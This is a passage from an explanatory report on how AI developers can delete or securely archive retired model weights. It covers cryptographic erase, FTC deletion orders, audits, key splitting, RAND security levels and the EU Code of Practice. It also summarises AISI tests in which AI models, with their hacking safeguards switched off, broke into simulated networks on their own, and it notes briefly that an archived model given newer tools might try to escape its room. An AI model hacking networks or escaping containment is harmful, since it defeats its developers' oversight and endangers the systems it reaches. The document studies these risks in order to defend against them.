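Overwriting is the weakest method, partly because solid-state drives keep spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach, where old data may survive. Shredding a drive leaves little doubt that its data is gone, but the developer has to know which drives to shred. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A cloud storage service may split that file across many drives that also hold other customers' files, so nobody can simply shred them all.

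Destroying the encryption key avoids this problem. NIST calls the technique cryptographic erase, and it works in three steps:

1. Before saving the weights, the developer's system generates a random key, typically 256 bits long, and uses it to encrypt the file.
2. Only the encrypted file goes onto the drives. To load the model, software needs both the file and the key.
3. To delete the model, the developer destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted file may still exist, but nobody can read it.

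A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys each second would need around 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. An attacker would do better to look for a forgotten copy of the key. A copy of the key could be easier to hide than the weights, since 256 bits fit on a slip of paper.

Unlike the other methods, cryptographic erase disables even copies the developer has lost track of, provided they are still encrypted with the same key. If a thief stole the encrypted file but not the key, destroying the key makes the stolen copy permanently useless. The developer needs a separate key for each model, because destroying a key that protects the whole archive deletes everything in it.

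The current edition gives much more attention to this technique. According to NIST (2025), it widens the range of keys that owners may use, explains how to wipe them and clarifies when a key managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The last point matters to developers that store weights with a cloud provider, which may also manage the keys. For nearly all other techniques, NIST now refers readers to other standards. In a bulletin on the *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST adds that the new edition covers how far to trust a vendor's implementation. A drive may report that an erasure succeeded even if it was done incorrectly.

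### Copies that survive

Destroying an encryption key does not affect copies of the weights saved unencrypted or under another key. A model can't normally run while its weights are encrypted, so each machine that serves it has to decrypt them. Researchers may then save the decrypted weights elsewhere.

Backup systems cause a different problem because they exist to undo deletions. They often keep old versions of files for weeks or months, in case an employee deletes something by mistake or an attacker does so on purpose. The developer hasn't finished deleting the model until those versions expire.

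Cloud partners and customers that run a model on their own premises have their own backups and keys. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment. Such a document would help an investigator find copies of the weights. But to make a partner delete them, a developer needs a contract that requires deletion, ideally with a deadline and a right to inspect.

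A developer that deletes only a model's released file can leave a nearly equivalent model behind. Engineers often make compressed versions, which use less precise numbers and cost less to run. A fully fine-tuned version also keeps most of the original's abilities. These variants are easy to overlook because their names and contents differ from the original's.

Even a careful developer can miss a copy of a model's weights. If there are twelve copies, and the developer has a 98% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance of erasing all twelve is 0.98¹², or about 78%. At least one copy would survive about one time in five.

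A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an older one, as Microsoft did when it trained Orca on explanations from GPT-4. Deleting GPT-4 would not change Orca. How much of a dangerous ability the new model gains probably depends on which answers it is trained on. A model trained on ordinary conversations might pick up the older model's style and general reasoning but little of its knowledge of viruses. Outsiders can also distill a model by training on answers they collect while it is in service, and the developer may never find out.

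Deletion also does not remove a usable copy that someone has already stolen. A developer that suspects a theft may even have a reason to keep its own copy, because investigators could use it to study what the thief can now do.

### Models that regulators ordered companies to delete

Since at least 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete algorithms because of the misuse of personal data. The FTC alleged that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had misrepresented how it would use information it collected through a Facebook app. According to Digiday, the final order required the firm to destroy the data and any work product that came from them, "including any algorithms or equations".

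A second case, in 2021, involved AI models directly. Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and, according to the FTC's order, also did business as Paravision. Skadden (2021), a law firm, lists what the company had to delete:

- Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Data from users who did not expressly consent to their use within 90 days.
- Any models or algorithms that Everalbum had developed, even partly, with its users' biometric information.

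Skadden described this as the FTC's first order to delete AI models, which fits the record better than a broader claim by the lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021). They thought it was the FTC's first order to delete intellectual property built on improperly obtained data, but the Cambridge Analytica order makes that doubtful.

Before then, the FTC had sometimes let companies keep such algorithms even when they had to delete the data, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair in 2021, compared the new approach to making a company give up money it had earned through deceptive marketing. The FTC used the remedy again in 2023, when it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell third parties to do the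 same.

The FTC usually checks compliance through written reports that a company submits under penalty of perjury. It can then demand records or question employees. Managers therefore have a strong reason not to lie, but the process doesn't require an inspector to search the company's drives for surviving copies.

A sworn statement of deletion may be adequate in a privacy case, where the FTC wants to stop a company from profiting from the model. A company can hardly profit from a backup it has forgotten. But for a developer worried about theft, a forgotten backup is among the worst outcomes, because nobody is guarding it. A sworn statement therefore can't establish that deletion was thorough enough for security.

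The wording of the orders is still useful because it covers anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so the FTC didn't have to name each variant. A developer could define a deleted model in the same way, to include compressed and fine-tuned versions. Distilled models are harder to fit in because the definition, taken literally, could require a company to delete every later model that had learned from a few of the old one's answers. It would make more sense to test those models for the dangerous ability and delete only the ones that have it.

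### What an auditor could confirm

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted, although a developer can show that it still has a model by running it on questions an auditor chooses. An auditor therefore has to break a claim of deletion into parts, some much easier to check than others.

| Claim | How an auditor could check it | How convincing the result would be |
|---|---|---|
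| The developer is deleting the right model | Run it shortly beforehand, and compare the file's digital fingerprint with one recorded at retirement | Very |
| The key no longer exists | Watch the device that holds the key wipe it, and review records of key backups | Fairly, if the key never left the device |
| Every known copy is gone | Inspect a sample of the storage and get signed statements from partners | Fairly |
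| The list of copies is complete | Compare it with records of file transfers and of machines that ran the model | Moderately, if the records are good |
| Nobody took a copy earlier | Search the access logs as far back as they go | Not very |

A digital fingerprint is a short number that software calculates from a model's entire weights file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a developer can't pass off another file as the model. For the same reason, an auditor can't rely on fingerprints to find compressed or fine-tuned copies.

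Most of these checks have to begin before the deletion. An auditor who arrives a month later can read the paperwork but can't establish which file the developer destroyed or whether the key ever left its device. Good records from when the model was in service would matter even more, because they are the main evidence about copies that nobody listed.

An outside auditor could also hold part of the key. Software can divide a key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything about the whole. The developer keeps one and the auditor keeps the other, so both must agree before anyone can load the model. To delete the model, the auditor destroys its part and doesn't have to trust the developer to do the same. The arrangement fails if the developer secretly saved the full key or the decrypted weights during an earlier session. A careless auditor could also destroy the model by accident.

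About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review does not cover outcomes. A similar review of deletion could show that employees took every required step, but not that those steps deleted every copy of the weights.

### When deletion is better than strong storage

Secure storage makes theft less likely but can't rule it out, so a developer has to weigh the remaining risk against the value of keeping the model. The deciding factor can be how long stolen weights would remain harmful.

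The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a well-guarded archive has a 0.1% chance of theft each year, and a theft would do 5,000 units of harm before open models catch up and none afterwards. The expected harm is then 5 units a year until they catch up. Suppose also that the weights are worth 2 units a year to researchers and others, and that guarding them costs 1 unit a year. The table shows the result of keeping them for ten years.

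| Time until open models catch up | Value of keeping the weights | Cost of guarding them | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 3 years | 20 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 years | 20 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Here the developer should keep the model if open models will catch up within two years and delete it if they will take longer. Keeping it for a trial year would not help, because the danger comes first and the benefits arrive only after open models have caught up. The first year alone brings a net loss of 4 units.

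By this reasoning, deletion is most attractive for a model with a rare and lasting ability to cause severe harm, especially if few people need its exact weights. A version that researchers trained to be good at a dangerous task so they could measure the risk could fit that description. A developer may need it only for a few months of testing.

Deletion also makes more sense when the developer can't store the weights securely. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reliably stop the most capable states from stealing weights. If such a state was determined to get a particular model, even an expensive archive might not protect it. A company that is going out of business has a similar problem, because its security staff will leave and its creditors may want to sell the weights. Unless a trustworthy organization can take over the archive, it is probably safer to destroy the encryption key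 while the staff are still there.

Guarding weights takes money and attention every year, and in Europe a developer's duty to protect them can last until it has securely deleted them. Ending this work is a good reason to delete a model nobody needs, even if its theft would do only modest harm. A pending lawsuit or an unexplained incident is a reason to wait, because deletion could destroy evidence.

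### Deleting only some of the copies

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and deleting everything. Suppose a retired model has one archive copy with a 0.1% chance of theft each year and five poorly guarded working copies with a 1% chance each. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is:

1 − 0.999 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 5.0%

Deleting the archive copy would lower this only to 4.9%, and the developer would lose its best-protected copy. Deleting the five working copies instead would lower it to 0.1% and still preserve the model. For most retired models, removing poorly guarded duplicates is therefore the first step, whatever the developer decides about the archive.

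The number of copies can be a misleading measure of the risk that a model will be stolen. Ten copies in one data center may share the same locks, passwords and administrators, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach them all, and deleting nine would make little difference. The developer reduces that risk more by deleting every copy at one location, such as a research cluster or a former partner's servers.

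Deleting variants leaves a thief fewer versions to choose from. The case for deletion is stronger for versions without trained refusals, since they save an attacker the work of removing the refusals. The case for deleting the base model is less clear. It may offer more room for new training methods than the released version, and outside researchers have rarely used it. But a thief could still fine-tune the released version, and no experiment has measured how much harder deleting the base model makes an attacker's work. Intermediate training checkpoints are easier to give up once the developer has finished studying the training run.

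Anthropic could do much of this without breaking its promise, which doesn't cover base models or intermediate checkpoints or set a minimum number of copies for each model. But keeping only one copy would be unwise, because one failed drive or lost key could then destroy a model the company had promised to preserve.

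## How can an archive of weights be protected for years?

A developer can guard a retired model better than one in service, because hardly anyone needs the file. RAND (2024) wrote its recommendations for models that have to stay online, and it notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A model in service is decrypted on many machines, takes requests from outside users all day and depends on engineers who keep changing the software around it. A developer can keep an archived model on drives with no network connection and have a handful of employees look after it. A researcher who wants to use it can wait a week.

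Keeping archived weights offline matters most against governments. RAND warned in 2024 that companies couldn't yet protect internet-connected systems from a determined state. Its benchmark for SL5, its highest security level, puts weights not in production use on a completely isolated network.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that a company must cut the number to the low tens to secure the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Much of the disagreement was about lost productivity, which is less of a concern for an archive because few people's daily work depends on it.

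### What gets harder over the years

Some of these advantages fade over time. An engineer may copy the weights for an experiment and change jobs two years later, leaving a copy that nobody else knows about. The people who run the archive also leave. If five employees know how it works and each has a 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all five will have left after ten years is (1 − 0.85¹⁰)⁵, or about one in three.

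Drives fail, and manufacturers stop making the machines that read old formats. The developer therefore has to copy the weights to new hardware every few years. Each move leaves behind old drives that someone must destroy.

Encryption should age more slowly. A large quantum computer would cut the search for a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. Sending the key is a likelier weakness. Companies often send keys over networks using public-key encryption, and a large quantum computer could break the older kinds. A thief could copy the encrypted file and the encrypted key today and wait for such a machine. Re-encrypting the archive later would not protect the stolen copy. The developer can avoid this risk by having employees carry the keys by hand or by sending them with newer, quantum-resistant encryption.

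Losing the key makes the weights permanently unusable, just as destroying it on purpose would. A key could be lost because a device fails or the only person who knows a passphrase leaves.

The company that holds the weights may not last, and Anthropic's promise to keep its weights leaves open what would happen if Anthropic were sold. A buyer would get the drives and probably the employees who hold the keys, but might spend much less on protecting the weights.

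### From scattered copies to one encrypted file

The first step is a register of every copy. For each copy, it should list the exact version, the file's digital fingerprint, the location, which encryption key opens it, the reason for keeping it and the date of the next review. It should identify the owner by job title, because a named person may leave. To find copies that nobody reported, the developer can search storage bills, file-transfer records and lists of machines that ran the model. RAND points out that weights can take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent.

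RAND includes the monitoring of copies from SL2 upward. It calls gathering them on a few controlled systems a prerequisite for many other protections.

The second step is to remove duplicates. Before deleting any, the developer should load the copy it intends to keep, run it on a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with saved ones. Otherwise, it may discover after deleting the others that the copy it kept is damaged.

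The third step is to encrypt the remaining file with a key used for no other model, so that a thief needs both the file and the key. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, which gives monitoring software a good chance of detecting the theft. The key is only 32 bytes long, so its theft is much harder to detect. Once the file is encrypted, its security depends mainly on protecting the key, and a developer that leaves the key on an ordinary server has gained little.

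### Five holders, any three of whom can open the archive

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, each of five people holds a number called a share. Any three shares are enough to calculate the key, while two reveal nothing about it.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the key is 42. Software picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and calculates each holder's share from the holder's number x:

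share = 42 + 17x + 5x², keeping only the remainder after division by 97

For the fourth holder, the sum is 42 + 68 + 80 = 190, which leaves a remainder of 93 when divided by 97. The five shares are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. The software then erases the key and the two random numbers.

Suppose holders 2, 3 and 4 meet. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so their shares are enough to find its value at x = 0, which is the key. For these three holders the formula is:

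6 × 96 − 8 × 41 + 3 × 93 = 527, which leaves a remainder of 42

Two holders can't work out the key, because for each of the 97 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through both of their points. So they know no more about the key than an outsider. Real systems use the same method with a prime number large enough for a 256-bit key.

If two of the five holders lose their shares, the other three can still open the archive. If a third share is lost, the model can't be recovered. An attacker who bribes or hacks two holders learns nothing about the key, but can reconstruct it with a third share. If two dishonest holders hand in false shares and all five take part, the developer can try each of the ten possible groups of three until one decrypts the file correctly. But if two holders have lost their shares, any one of the remaining three can block access by refusing to take part.

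The table compares ways of holding a key, using invented percentages. It assumes that over ten years each holder has a 10% chance of losing what they hold and a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that the key is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the whole key | 10% | 5% |
| Five people each hold the whole key | 0.001% | 23% |
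| Five people hold shares, and all five are needed | 41% | 0.00003% |
| Five people hold shares, and any three are enough | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The 3-of-5 arrangement does better than a single holder on both counts. Checking the shares every year and replacing missing ones would reduce the ten-year risk of loss to about 0.01%. To replace a missing share, the software picks new random numbers for the same key and gives every holder a new share. But any three old shares still reveal the key, so the change improves security only if at least three of the old five are gone.

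These figures depend on the holders failing independently. Five employees who keep their shares on the same kind of company laptop could lose all of them to one attack. Storing the shares on separate offline devices in different buildings would be safer, preferably with some of the holders outside the company.

The split of shares between employees and outsiders also affects what happens if the company fails. If employees hold three shares and outsiders two, the company can open the archive alone, and a chaotic bankruptcy could leave the outsiders one share short of the three they need. If outsiders hold three, they can recover the key after a collapse, but they could also combine their shares without permission. That risk is reduced because they would still need the encrypted file. A contract could give them the file only if the company fails, and could require their consent before a buyer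 gets it.

### Opening the archive for research

An archive that never opens is of little use to researchers, but the weights are most exposed while someone is running them. A developer can limit that exposure with a procedure like this:

1. A researcher requests a particular model in writing, describes the experiment and lists the results that need to leave the room.
2. Three key holders read the request separately and bring their shares to a guarded room.
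3. Staff fetch the encrypted drive and connect it to a computer with no outside connection. The computer combines the shares and decrypts the weights into working memory, which it loses when it is switched off.
4. The researcher works through a simple program that accepts prompts and returns results but can't copy the weights.
5. Staff review the results before they leave, switch off the computer and return the drive.

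RAND recommends most of these measures for protecting weights in general. Its SL3 benchmark includes approval by several people and programs that make copying harder. SL4 adds delayed review and a hardware limit on how much data can leave, and SL5 adds supervision for everyone.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them very useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work. For an archive, the first group is probably right, at least for experiments that need only the model's answers. A million answers of 500 tokens each take up about two gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. With a limit of two gigabytes per session, researchers could export all of those answers in one session, while a thief would need a thousand sessions to steal the weights.

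Research on a model's internal workings is harder to fit under such a limit, because the numbers a model computes while answering can quickly take up more space than its weights. Researchers would have to do most of the analysis inside the room and take out only summaries.

If each session requires three busy people, researchers will soon want to leave a decrypted copy running between visits. The developer could reduce this pressure by grouping experiments into a few long sessions a year. The room also has to prevent the model from escaping, since an old model with newer tools may be capable of hacking.

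Access logs are more useful in an archive than on a busy server. If the archive is normally opened four times a year, a fifth entry stands out. The developer has to keep the log where the archive's administrators can't alter it, and someone outside their team has to read it.

### RAND's levels and the EU Code

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists similar protections for unreleased weights in Appendix 4.2 of its safety and security chapter. AI companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the listed protections is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The table shows how these lists match the archive design.

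| Archive control | Where RAND introduces it | Appendix 4.2 of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | SL2 | A secure registry of every device and location that stores weights |
| No copies on laptops or other stray devices | SL2 | Access controls, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Encryption | SL1, with managed keys from SL2 | At least 256-bit security in storage and transport, with keys on a dedicated security chip |
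| Approval by several people | SL3 | Not listed |
| Offline storage | SL4 (isolation) and SL5 (a completely isolated network) | Not listed |
| Safe use of the weights | SL4 (confidential computing) | Decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing where appropriate |
| Guarded rooms | SL2, stricter at each level | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular inspections |

A company could follow Appendix 4.2 and still fall well short of SL5, because the appendix does not include offline storage. It was written for models in service as well as stored ones, and a model in service can't be offline. A company can keep an archive offline at little extra cost.

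The rule about security chips suits an archive less well. Such a chip usually belongs to one machine, and if the chip fails, a key stored nowhere else is lost. For long storage, a developer would do better to split the key among people and use the chip only during a session. The Code allows a company to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal.

In 2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not yet ready for everyday use. A developer could test it in an archive before relying on it for a large public service, since a failure in the archive would delay an experiment rather than cut off millions of customers.

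Both lists deal with theft. RAND mentions a model's availability as important but excludes it from the study, and none of the measures in Appendix 4.2 is meant to prevent the weights from being lost. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still lose a model because its only drive failed.

### Every backup is also a target

A second copy protects a model from fire, failed drives and mistakes, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. Suppose each unencrypted copy has a 5% chance of being destroyed over ten years and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that these risks are independent. Adding a second copy then lowers the chance of losing every copy from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance of at least one theft from 1% to about 2%.

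| Copies | Chance of losing the model | Chance that a thief gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 4% |

The second copy reduces the risk of loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 1 point, so it is worth having if losing the model would be at least a fifth as bad as having it stolen. The third copy reduces the risk of loss by only 0.24 points and raises the risk of theft by about 1 point again. To be worth adding, it would require loss to be about four times as bad as theft. If the copies are unencrypted, two would often be the right number, and one or none would be right for a very dangerous model.

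Encrypting the weights and splitting the key among several holders makes extra copies much safer. A thief who takes an encrypted copy can't read the two terabytes of data unless three holders also fail to protect their parts of the key. The developer can then keep three or four copies in distant places and focus on protecting the key. It still shouldn't publish the encrypted file, because someone could save a copy and decrypt it if the key later leaked.

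The key involves the same tradeoff, and RAND's strictest level, SL5, firmly favors secrecy. Its benchmark includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars alternative access and systems for retrieving keys. A spare key in a lawyer's safe would clearly violate this policy. A 3-of-5 arrangement seems compatible if the shares are the only way to obtain the key, because an attacker would have no separate recovery route to use. But the developer would then lose the model if three shares were lost.

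How much a developer should favor secrecy over protection against loss depends on why it is keeping the model. If it has promised to preserve the weights indefinitely, a 3-of-7 arrangement, which still works after four shares are lost, may suit it better. If it is keeping a dangerous model only for a short study, it could require four of five holders and accept a greater risk of loss.

### Proving that the weights still exist

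Outsiders can't see whether an archived model still exists. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers regularly publish mathematical proofs that they still hold the file. It argues that this would make promises of preservation more credible, including to future AI models.

The proposal builds on an existing technique called proof of retrievability. A simple version has four steps:

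1. When the developer archives a model, software divides the file into blocks and calculates one short fingerprint for all of them. The developer publishes the fingerprint.
2. Every few months, a random number that nobody could have predicted selects some of the blocks.
3. The developer uses those blocks to calculate a short proof and publishes it.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the original fingerprint without seeing the weights.

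The check has to pick blocks at random. A developer could delete the file, keep its fingerprint and republish that fingerprint every year, but it couldn't answer questions about unpredictable blocks it no longer had. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 460 random blocks would detect the loss about 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰).

The post acknowledges an obvious loophole, which is that a company could register a file full of zeros and prove that it still had it. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the registered file is the real model. For models already in storage, this could be difficult and might depend on the company's internal records or on comparing the model's answers with old ones. The post also suggests that companies publish a first proof when they release a model, so that an auditor can later link the archived file to the released model.

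*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) could help with part of this problem. It describes how a developer can generate evidence during training that it carried out the computations that produced a set of weights. This evidence ties the weights to a training run, but a developer that didn't keep it can't create it years later. The evidence also doesn't show that customers used those weights rather than another version.

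Even with an honest auditor, a proof of retention can't show that no thief has a copy of the weights, that the company still has software to run the model or that it will keep the file next year. If the registered file is encrypted, a company that has lost the key can also still pass every check. Proofs based on the decrypted weights would avoid this problem, but the company would have to decrypt the archive each time. It might be better for the key holders to show once a year that their shares still work by decrypting a small test file encrypted with the same key.

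The post calls the method strictly safer than giving the weights to a third party because it creates no new copies. It does avoid new copies, but someone has to connect an offline drive to a computer for every proof, which carries its own risk. Running one check a year on an isolated machine, and having an employee carry the short result out, would keep that risk small. If a proof were late, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

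### Attackers improve while the file stays the same

An archive built in 2026 may have to withstand attackers in 2036, and AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder test, on a network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help.

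The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

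Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one might be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz adds that AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The tests therefore show what these models can do once they have a foothold in a network where nobody responds to intrusions. They provide less evidence about whether the models could get in from outside or avoid an alert security team. AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that begin with a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

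AISI also considers the network unusual because it was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's premises. A dedicated archive network would probably share these features, so they matter less for an archive than for an ordinary company.

In other tests, some targets still resisted attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

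Designing an archive around that last result would be unwise. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. If the faster rate continued for three years, the tasks would become about 200 times longer. Nobody can be confident in such a projection, but an archive's owner has to plan for something like it. This ability is also unlikely to stay with a few companies for that long, because open models have stayed close behind closed ones in hacking. AISI cautions that its measurements of this lag don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

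### Which protections still hold?

The models in AISI's test tried to recover an administrator account's scrambled password, which would have given them control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. A useful way to judge an archive is to assume that an attacker already has similar control of the developer's ordinary network.

| Control | Still works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
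| Offline storage | The drives and the computer that reads them never join a network | Staff connect them briefly for updates or convenience |
| Encryption | The key exists only during a session, on an isolated machine | The key sits on a server that administrators can reach |
| Split key | Each share is on its own offline device | Several holders keep their shares on company laptops |
| Approval by several people | Holders confirm requests in person | Approval is a click in an online system that the attacker controls |
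| Logs | A separate system stores them and can't erase entries | The network's administrators can edit them |

Offline storage protects weights best because even a skilled hacker can't reach a disconnected drive over a network. An attacker would need help from an employee or a burglar, or would have to fool a key holder with a forged request. AI could make forged messages and voices more convincing, so key holders have good reason to meet in person.

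An archive on a separate part of the company's network is much less secure. Its software may go for years without updates because nobody wants to disturb it. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. An archive server last updated in 2026 would still have every flaw that people later found in its software.

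Ordinary carelessness may still be the greater danger. When AI models reached real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, the NCSC said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A forgotten copy of the weights on an old research server is the kind of target such attacks would find.

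Cheap attacks make archived weights harder to protect. A skilled human team has to choose its targets and would rarely choose an old model first. An attacker who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can try every server a developer has, including those that store old models.

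## What do current rules and company policies require for stored weights?

The European Union's *Code of Practice* has the clearest rule on stored weights. Companies that sign the Code must keep protecting a model's weights after retirement until they publish or securely delete them. But the duty has a broad exemption, and much of the testing and reporting that could reveal a growing danger ends when the model leaves the market. Companies' own policies and American laws mostly concern the release and use of models and affect stored weights only indirectly.

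### Who has to follow the EU Code

The EU's AI Act sets extra obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both exceed this threshold.

The independent experts who led the drafting assumed these obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to limit the obligations to the frontier.

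That advice could affect archived models. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a retired model soon falls behind them. A developer might therefore argue that an archived model no longer poses a systemic risk in the legal sense. The Code contains no procedure for dropping a model on these grounds, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed.

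Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it complies in another way.

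Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect weights from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release "along the entire model lifecycle". Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers, who are much weaker than a determined state.

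A signatory has to consider both the current and expected capabilities of its models when setting the goal. It then has to adopt the security measures in the Code's appendices or equivalent ones.

### When is a model "inferior" to an open one?

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, but the Code doesn't define "inferior", and several practical questions remain open:

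- **Which capabilities count?** The word could refer to average performance, to every capability, or only to the dangerous ones.
- **How should the developer test the two models?** If it runs the stored model with scaffolding from 2025 and the open one with scaffolding from 2026, the stored model may look weaker than it is.
- **How large must the difference be?** Qwen3's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, for instance, was well within the range of uncertainty.
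- **Who decides, and how often?** Commitment 6 doesn't require approval from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, or a new comparison after a certain time.

For comparisons under Commitment 6, the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version of a model. A developer therefore has to compare each stored version separately, and an exemption for the released version doesn't automatically cover a variant that researchers trained to be better at hacking. The open model it is compared with must also be a single version.

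An example with invented scores shows how much depends on the first question.

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Open model A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Open model B | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |

The stored model is exempt if "inferior" refers to the average, because both open models have a higher one, but not if it refers to every capability, because neither open model beats it at both hacking and biology. The second, stricter reading would require protection that adds no safety, since an attacker could download both open models, use A for hacking and B for biology, and gain nothing from stealing the stored model.

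Without model B, the looser reading would still exempt the stored model because A has a higher average, but stealing it would give an attacker 10 extra points in biology. Neither reading matches marginal risk, which depends on the best open model for each kind of attack.

Even within hacking, the answer can depend on which test a developer uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on AISI's short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the long attack, so a developer comparing only these two models could have justified opposite conclusions.

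Under the Code, signatories should interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. This supports comparing models on each dangerous capability separately. An average score dominated by office work and school-style math would be a poor basis for deciding whether to guard a model that is unusually good at biology.

The drafters wrote a much more careful test for another purpose. A signatory can skip some evaluations if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To show this for a particular risk, it must meet three conditions:

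1. It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the older one on tests of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The signatory also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. Commitment 6 doesn't require this test, but a developer could adapt it to compare the stored model with the open model, instead of the new model with the older one. That would give "inferior" a meaning that an outsider could check.

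The exemption applies only while a better model's weights "are publicly available for download". Read literally, this means the stored model would lose its exemption if the only better open model disappeared from the internet, even though attackers who had already downloaded that model would still have it. This is unlikely to matter often, because popular open models have many copies.

The Code's security requirements for a stored model can also end abruptly. Signatories may introduce security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase, but the Code does not provide for reducing them in stages, so a stored model is either covered or exempt. A developer may still protect an exempt model, and has good reason to if it is unsure about the comparison.

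### A safety margin without a number

Before a signatory develops, sells or uses a model, it has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin in that decision because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, and the assessment may have missed some of them, perhaps because of weak elicitation. The margin also allows for the possibility that safeguards fail or become easier to get around.

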